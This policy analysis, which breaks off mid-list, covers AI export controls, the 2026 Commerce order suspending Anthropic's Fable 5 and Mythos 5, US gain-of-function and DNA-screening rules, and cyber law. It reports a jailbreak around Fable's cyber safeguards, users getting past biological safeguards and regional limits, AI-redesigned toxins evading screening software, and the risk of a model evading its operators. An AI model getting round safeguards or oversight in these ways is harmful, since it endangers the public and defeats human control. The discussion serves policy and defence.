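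Security researchers objected that the entries described their work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a program that proves an attacker could use the flaw, and sends it to the software's maker in another country. Companies also test their own networks with tools that break in as an attacker would. When BIS proposed rules to implement the entries in 2015, researchers and technology companies opposed them so strongly that BIS abandoned the draft, and the American government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The amended controls took effect in the United States in 2022, with a broad licence exception for cybersecurity exports.

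The process took more than eight years. The original entries described the tools well enough, but attackers and defenders use the same tools. The 2017 amendment helped because it took into account why people were sharing the information.

The other precedent concerns biology. In January 2025 BIS tightened controls on high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and on certain liquid chromatography mass spectrometers, which can identify the proteins in a sample (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). BIS was concerned partly because these instruments produce detailed data that could help developers build biological AI models. The licence requirement nevertheless depends on the instrument's specifications, whether or not the buyer uses AI. Customs officers can find these instruments in a shipment much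 more easily than they can find a dataset on a server.

### From chips to model weights

BIS began its AI controls with hardware, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. It has revised the rules repeatedly since. The chip entries rely on a measurable proxy called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. In January 2026, Miller & Chevalier note, the government loosened the rules for some advanced chips by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

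The Biden administration's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended the controls to AI models. A new list entry, 4E091, covered the *model weights*, or trained parameters, of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. The threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, so that a company would not need a licence to export a closed model no better than one anyone could download.

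The rule would have affected many companies outside the United States. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), model weights from a foreign data centre, including fine-tuned versions, came under American law if the data centre ran on controlled chips. Companies in listed allied countries could receive weights without a licence if their storage facilities met set security standards. Cloud providers training a large model for a customer from outside those countries had to treat the work as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the result.

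BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The rule remained legally in effect, as GAO, Congress's audit office, found a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Harvard Law Review incorrectly describes it as rescinded from May 2025. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed entry 4E091, so the American list no longer has an entry for model weights, though the catch-all controls can still apply to them.

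The entry would have missed some leading models anyway. Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, although Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have passed it. The entry also covered only transferring weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, as the leading American developers mostly do, would not have needed a licence to serve foreign customers.

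### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but Fable 5 had added safeguards against requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. A week earlier, the president had signed the executive order on voluntary testing of models' cyber skills.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Formally, the letter required a licence for access rather than banning it. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it switched both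 models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a *jailbreak*) that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was little more than giving the model a particular program's code and telling it to fix any flaws it found. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards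 without finding a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation. According to a report from a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

Anthropic's account of the demonstration is more detailed than the government's, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The account also leaves open whether a technique that exposed minor flaws in one test might expose serious ones in another, since the model behind Fable's safeguards was as capable as Mythos. The government could have had testers try the technique on harder targets and published the result, at least in outline, but it published no such evidence at the time of the order.

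Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce then lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns.

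### Is remote access an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a section of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the regulations, a catch-all control on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

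Section 744.22 was a poor fit for so broad an order because it names specific countries, while the letter's licence requirement applied worldwide, even to a Canadian paralegal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Both grounds also require an export. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or underlying technology. In 2016 it added that a "release" of technology has to reveal something about it, so potential access is not enough. Fable's users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give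 BIS power over remote access. The bill was still pending in June. It would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might control: a model's weights, its answers and access to it. The case for each is different.

| Target of the control | Fit with export law | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Good, since they are the technology itself | Foreign staff and partners who handle the files |
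| Answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such information |
| Any access | Disputed | Every foreign user |

The government's best argument for controlling access is probably distillation, since a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. On this view, selling access gradually hands over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. Distillation may well be easier than reconstructing source code, which weakens the analogy. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the danger justifies limits on unusually heavy use much better than it justifies a ban on every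 foreign user.

The letter applied to the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. A control on the answers would have been easier to defend, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the entries that came out of the Wassenaar dispute already cover technology for developing intrusion software. BIS might have required a licence for answers that help foreigners write such software, with the exemption for people who disclose flaws.

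Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain the model or pass it on. The exemption still creates a problem for the government. There was an export only if answering a question releases the model, and in that case Anthropic was releasing Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which begins to look like publication.

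Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the 2018 Act and deprived it of a model it had a contractual right to use. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from a related set of presidential powers over foreign trade.

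A week later Commerce lifted the restrictions, which left no order for a court to cancel. Courts usually dismiss such cases as moot, unless the government seems likely to repeat the action. No court appears to have ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export, so Commerce could try the same theory in another letter.

### Deciding which models to control

If Congress gave BIS clear power over remote access, BIS would still need a standard for when to use that power, and Hoefer describes two. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than other available tools already allow. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too.

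Anthropic's defence relied on incremental risk. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, blocking Fable would cost American companies business and do little to stop an attacker, who could switch to an uncontrolled model. The strongest argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may get it too late. The test is also easier to apply because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But almost every leading model has some ability that could worry them, so without further limits the test could bring most of the industry under licensing.

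The AI Diffusion Rule leaned towards incremental risk, because its threshold could rise as open-weight models improved. The June letter gave no test, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. This made the order look arbitrary, and some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves the security concern was false, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic differently from its rivals.

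The one real advantage of an "is informed" letter is speed. BIS can stop an export within hours, while an ordinary rule can take months and a statute years. That would be valuable if a model turned out to give attackers a dangerous new ability. But officials can also act before they have checked the facts or thought through the consequences. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could keep foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, from accessing the models. The second letter exempted those employees two weeks later.

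Despite the dispute, there was some agreement about the principle. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step, in which BIS would publish technical criteria in an existing temporary category of the control list so that every developer knew in advance which models need a licence.

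### Renting chips in another country

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to remote access, this time to chips. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent time on them in a data centre in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

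The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it does not treat renting a computer as an export. The licence requirement applies to the chip, and the customer's remote use is the end use that triggers it. If a data centre abroad takes on such a customer after the chip is delivered, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days from 19 November to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

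A "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. If they ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about

760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17

operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. But 90 days would be enough to train a genome model as large as Evo 2. The threshold makes sense for the biggest general-purpose models and does little about specialised biological ones.

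The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception depends on how the hardware is used, which may make it hard to enforce, because a company can use the same chips to rank videos one day and train a language model the next.

BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule depends on ownership and location because export law is mostly meant to keep technology from particular countries. An American company in Malaysia that meets the reporting requirements can receive the chips without a licence even if its safety practices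 are poor.

### What export law leaves out

Export controls don't apply when an American uses an American model to attack a US power grid, because nothing is exported. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, it could have obeyed the June order by blocking only foreigners, and any US citizen could still have used the jailbreak that worried the government. Criminal law would apply to a domestic attack, but export law doesn't require a developer to prevent one.

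Export officials also can't do much about weights that a developer has already published. Published weights are exempt from the controls, and even if Congress removed the exemption, copies would already be on computers around the world. Congress could require a licence before publication, though developers would probably challenge that on free-speech grounds. Such a law would also have no effect on open-weight models from China, which Americans can download freely under American export law.

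Officials can attach some safety conditions to an export licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, required secure storage of model weights, and a future rule could also require test results. But Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, questions whether a system built to control things can govern capabilities. The difficulty is greatest for loss of control, which can happen before a company sells anything. Export rules would not prohibit a developer with only American staff and customers from training a model that evades its operators and running it without any safety tests.

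## Does dual-use research policy cover biology done on a computer?

Export officials can stop a laboratory instrument at the border, but most biological research uses equipment and staff already in the country. Governments supervise much of this research by setting conditions on the experiments they fund. In the United States, this research policy places few limits on work done only on a computer. It mostly applies once a scientist plans to make an organism designed on the computer.

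Much of the dispute about dual-use research in biology concerns *gain of function*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) uses this term for any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen all the time in nature, and scientists also make them to learn how viruses spread and cause disease.

### From a list of germs to a list of outcomes

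The current line of American policy began in 2012, after two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Under a second policy, issued in 2014, universities also had to identify such work, and guidance in 2017 added a review of projects that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The Biden administration combined these policies in 2024 and lengthened the list of agents. It also encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could help design a dangerous agent, but did not require them to.

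The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, then withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy, although universities had prepared procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement took more than 14 months.

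The US government's July 2026 policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines with a two-part test. The project must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
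- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether flu can become resistant to a new drug. Making a resistant strain is one of the seven outcomes, but if the laboratory uses a weakened strain that cannot spread between people, the project probably does not meet the second part of the test and can go ahead. The project could lose its funding if the laboratory uses a strain that spreads easily.

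*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The new definition of a biological agent includes any natural, engineered or synthetic microorganism that can cause disease in a living thing. It would therefore cover a virus generated by a genome model as soon as somebody proposed to build it.

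Scientists now have less certainty about what the policy covers. They could look up a germ on the old list, but now have to predict what an experiment might produce and how society would cope. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy's explanation of "potential", for example, includes outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they think possible but highly unlikely. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a 2% chance is trivial.

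### Review and enforcement

The lead scientist on every federal life sciences proposal must state in writing whether it involves or might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the scientist and an institutional review committee with at least five qualified members first assess its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

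The agency sends these documents to a single national review body, whose members come from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. It should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work on a declared emergency or national security. The body's main task is to make sure the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The risk plan must therefore change the experiment enough to avoid the dangerous outcome, and safer laboratories alone are not sufficient.

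That makes the policy stricter than an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, though the text is inconsistent. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm to society. But the policy's opening describes the banned research as work that nobody should do "in any circumstance".

Enforcement relies on self-reporting, audits and the threat of losing funding. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of each year's statements that a project raises no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could lead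 to a fraud case.

Much of this system was still being set up in late 2026. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements in place. There is no record yet to show how strictly the review body will interpret the definition.

### Private money and pure computation

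The policy doesn't cover companies or private institutes that take no federal money. A university that takes federal money must look for dangerous research paid for by other funders and report it every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. According to a footnote, ending all such research in the United States would require legislation.

The other limit is the exemption for work done only on a computer, or *in silico*. A scientist may use federal money to train a model that designs new viruses, and to design one with that model. But the exemption ends if an "entity of concern" takes part, such as a laboratory in a country that American officials consider hostile. The policy can therefore treat two identical programs differently because of where one of the scientists works.

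There are good reasons for a broad exemption. A computer file cannot infect anyone, most designs would not work, and a huge amount of computational biology research is harmless. But the policy's definition of severe consequences includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread, and a published model can be such a hazard.

The two limits can also combine. A university could train a powerful design model with a federal grant and publish its weights, and a privately funded laboratory could then build one of its designs. The policy would restrict neither. Other rules, such as criminal law and the controls on listed germs, might apply, but no one would have had to review the model before its release.

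The policy creates an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with a dangerous design on a computer usually still needs the physical DNA. Most laboratories order it from companies that make *synthetic nucleic acids*, which are DNA or RNA built to a customer's specification. In *synthesis screening*, a supplier's software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is.

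Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private developers wrote screening software for the industry a few years later. The first federal conditions came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). So an AI-specific order produced a control that works the same way whether or not the customer used AI.

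The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone with federal life sciences funding, including subcontractors on a grant, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that to qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

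The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous and test the screeners with simulated attacks. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

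Three American specialists described the policy's weaknesses to *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises that reporting in Chinese. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders shorter than the 50-nucleotide cutoff and about the extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many older benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

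The largest gap is again privately funded work. A supplier with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen, and skipping it lets the supplier charge less than those that do.

On 3 June 2026, five months before the policy came out, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials asked Congress for a law without this gap. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) contains their call for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Artificial intelligence companies and some members of the main DNA suppliers' association also backed the call, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own product, but careful suppliers have a commercial interest in making their competitors bear the same costs.

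Congress has several bills to choose from. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The bill would also add audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to merge the best parts of two bipartisan bills and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

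*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two goals for 2030. The first is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The second is for criminals to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through, because 80% coverage does little good if everyone knows who the other 20% are. The federal policy works against the second goal because officials will publish a list of certified suppliers so that scientists know where to buy, although an unlisted supplier may still screen. A law covering the whole market would remove most of the problem.

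#### Why suppliers have the duties

The screening policy places responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools or the AI models behind them, as the Congressional Research Service puts it. This is partly because a supplier sees the exact sequence that a customer wants to turn into physical DNA, whoever or whatever designed it.

The government enforces this policy through grant conditions. These can control what a university buys, but they don't apply to an AI company that takes no grants and gives its model away on the internet. Regulating that company would require a different legal basis, probably a new statute.

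### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening on 16 December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, most of which is meant to help European companies grow. The Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) argues that missing or conflicting national rules on products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens raise costs for companies, put careful companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. Suppliers would have to find out who their customers are and why they need a "biotechnology product of concern", according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026).

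If adopted, the EU Biotech Act would bind suppliers directly instead of working through research grants, which would avoid the largest gap in the American system. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in April 2026 (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *European biotech act*). It would treat AI much as American policy does. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, screening duties would apply to products and benchtop machines, while an advisory group would monitor the risks from biological AI models.

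Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists it among its international documents.

| Measure | Who has duties | Is it binding? | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research policy, July 2026 | Federally funded scientists and institutions | As a condition of funding | Computational work exempt unless an entity of concern takes part |
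| US screening policy, November 2026 | Funded buyers and the suppliers that serve them | As a condition of funding, fully from October 2027 | No duties on developers |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Suppliers of products of concern and benchtop machines | Yes, if adopted | An advisory group monitors risks |
| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users | No | No duties on developers |

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty, to keep their access to the American market. That incentive is weaker while US rules cover only customers with federal grants.

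### Can screening recognise an AI design?

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats, but AI protein-design tools can change a protein's sequence a great deal in ways meant to preserve its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a team led by Microsoft researchers (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested whether such changes would defeat the software. They used open-source AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, then ran these through four screening programs.

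The programs did much worse on the redesigned proteins than on the originals, and the weakest program missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned ones. The team told the programs' developers about this before publishing and helped them write updates. After the updates, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

The experiment is strong evidence that the software had a blind spot and that developers could shrink it within months. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the blind spot was, because the team made none of the proteins and relied on computer predictions of which ones would keep their function, and many probably would not. The remaining 3% is a reason to check customers as well as sequences, because a new design does not make a false identity harder to spot.

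The result also complicates the case for technology-neutral rules. Screening applies to every order, however the customer designed it, but AI made it outdated, and researchers needed AI tools to discover this. A supplier that passed a test in 2024 and changed nothing could have met its obligations while missing most redesigned toxins. NIST's power to keep retesting screeners may therefore matter more than its first standards.

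### Can a chatbot help a novice in the laboratory?

Rules for general-purpose models respond to a different worry, that a chatbot could teach an untrained person skills that used to take years to learn. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either leading language models and the internet, or the internet alone, for five tasks simulating parts of the process of producing a virus.

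Only four people with AI (about 5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

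Because so few people finished, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole set. If p1 and p2 are the success rates of the two groups, and n1 and n2 their sizes, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2) ≈ √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

so a 95% interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The top of that range would nearly double the completion rate. The trial does rule out the idea that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks.

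The trial can't rule out much about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those it tested. It also did not test specialised design tools or trained biologists, who might gain more from advice because they already have the manual skills. Governments that want to base duties on biological capability would need to repeat such trials as models improve.

### How risky are the specialised tools?

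RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to compare specialised tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They identified more than 1,100 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced, which do jobs such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens. They placed 13 in the group of greatest concern. Eight of these were fully open, so anyone could download and change them.

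Governments can use the index to decide which tools to examine first. If its scores are roughly right, most tools need no special attention, and a rule for all biological AI would burden dozens of developers for each one whose tool warranted it. But the scores are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute to misuse. They don't measure whether anyone has succeeded in the laboratory with its help, and a high-risk score is little evidence of how much a tool adds to what textbooks, older software and similar tools already provide.

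The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, though many of the tools may be harmless enough not to need them.

### Regulating the models themselves

The United States has already tried a rule aimed at specialised models. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations, and about their safety tests. They did not need permission. The threshold was lower than the one for general models, which made sense because a model that learns only proteins or genomes can become very good at them with much less computing than a chatbot needs. The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

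The threshold had two weaknesses that a future version would need to fix. The first was that the word "mainly" left out mixed models. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses 1% of them on genomes. That is 5 × 10^23 operations, five times the biological threshold, but the developer has nothing to report because most of the model's data is text and its training used fewer than 10^26 operations in total.

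The threshold was also too high for small tools such as the downloadable version of ESM3. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, training that version would take about

6.5 × 10^21 / (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds

or roughly 4,500 hours of one chip's time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the bill would be under $14,000. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such a model would bring in a great many university laboratories, most of them working on things like enzymes and crop diseases.

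A better trigger would be a model's capabilities or its training data. Training data is attractive because only a small part of the world's biological data concerns viruses that infect people. The Arc Institute left viruses of humans and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data for this reason. But this protection is fragile in an open-weight model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training on data about such viruses could restore part of the missing ability.

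The harm to science is harder to measure. Open models let small laboratories do work they could never afford to repeat from scratch, and let other researchers find mistakes. Vaccine designers need to know how viruses escape immunity, but immune escape is also on the list of dangerous outcomes. Restrictions can frustrate people and can also fail in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The company called them "working scientists" and did not claim they meant any harm.

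On present evidence, the burden of licensing every specialised model would outweigh the benefit. The RAND index identifies a small group of worrying tools, and universal DNA screening would guard against misuse of all of them, as well as against harmful designs made without AI. Screening therefore deserves priority, but it cannot fully replace checks on models, because some suppliers will not screen and screening software will sometimes lag behind the design tools.

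A narrow rule could fall between licensing and the present exemption. Wittmann and colleagues faced the same conflict over their own data and let a biosecurity organisation decide which researchers could see the sensitive parts. Funding agencies could similarly ask grantees who build models for designing or altering human viruses to have the models assessed for misuse before release, and to limit access to approved users if the assessment reveals a serious problem. Like the rest of the research policy, this rule would not cover private developers. But it would affect few scientists, and it could use the written statements that the July policy already requires with every proposal.

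## Which rules apply to AI that can find and exploit software flaws?

Governments can guard against dangerous biological designs by having suppliers screen DNA orders. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step to screen, because a program that exploits a software flaw can do damage as soon as someone runs it. Rules against cyberattacks have to apply to the attacker, the maker of the flawed software, the organisation that uses it, or the developer of the model that found the flaw. Ordinary cybersecurity law covers the first three.

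### Attackers, makers and operators

Most cybersecurity law is technology-neutral. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, for example, makes it a crime to break into a computer, whether the attacker wrote the program used in the attack or got it from a chatbot.

| Rule | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Attackers and people who knowingly help them | Not to break into or damage computers |
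| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | People who find flaws (voluntary in most countries) | Tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU | Design products securely, fix flaws and report those that attackers are exploiting |
| EU NIS2 Directive (2022) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and water | Manage cyber risks and report serious incidents |

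None of these rules makes a developer check whether its model can find and exploit flaws. EU criminal law bans supplying hacking tools, but only if the supplier intends someone to commit a crime with them, and a company selling a coding assistant does not intend that. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers anyone who supplies a tool *believing* it is likely to be used in an attack. A prosecutor might argue that a developer with alarming test results held that belief, though this would stretch an offence meant for people who sell hacking tools.

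The Cyber Resilience Act can apply to an AI company that sells an app for customers to install. The company must then make the app hard to attack, but its duties under the Act don't depend on how well the app can attack other software. Similarly, NIS2 may require an AI company that runs a cloud service to protect its own network, but it doesn't require the company to test what its model could do to other networks.

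The disclosure rules are also limited. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, but this duty doesn't extend to others who find the flaw. If an AI developer's model finds flaws in other companies' products, American and EU law generally don't require the developer to tell anyone.

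Developers' binding duties come from AI-specific laws. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both cover some cyber risks, but the main US federal measure is voluntary.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The text published by the White House sets out a procedure in four steps:

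1. Within 60 days, agencies create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
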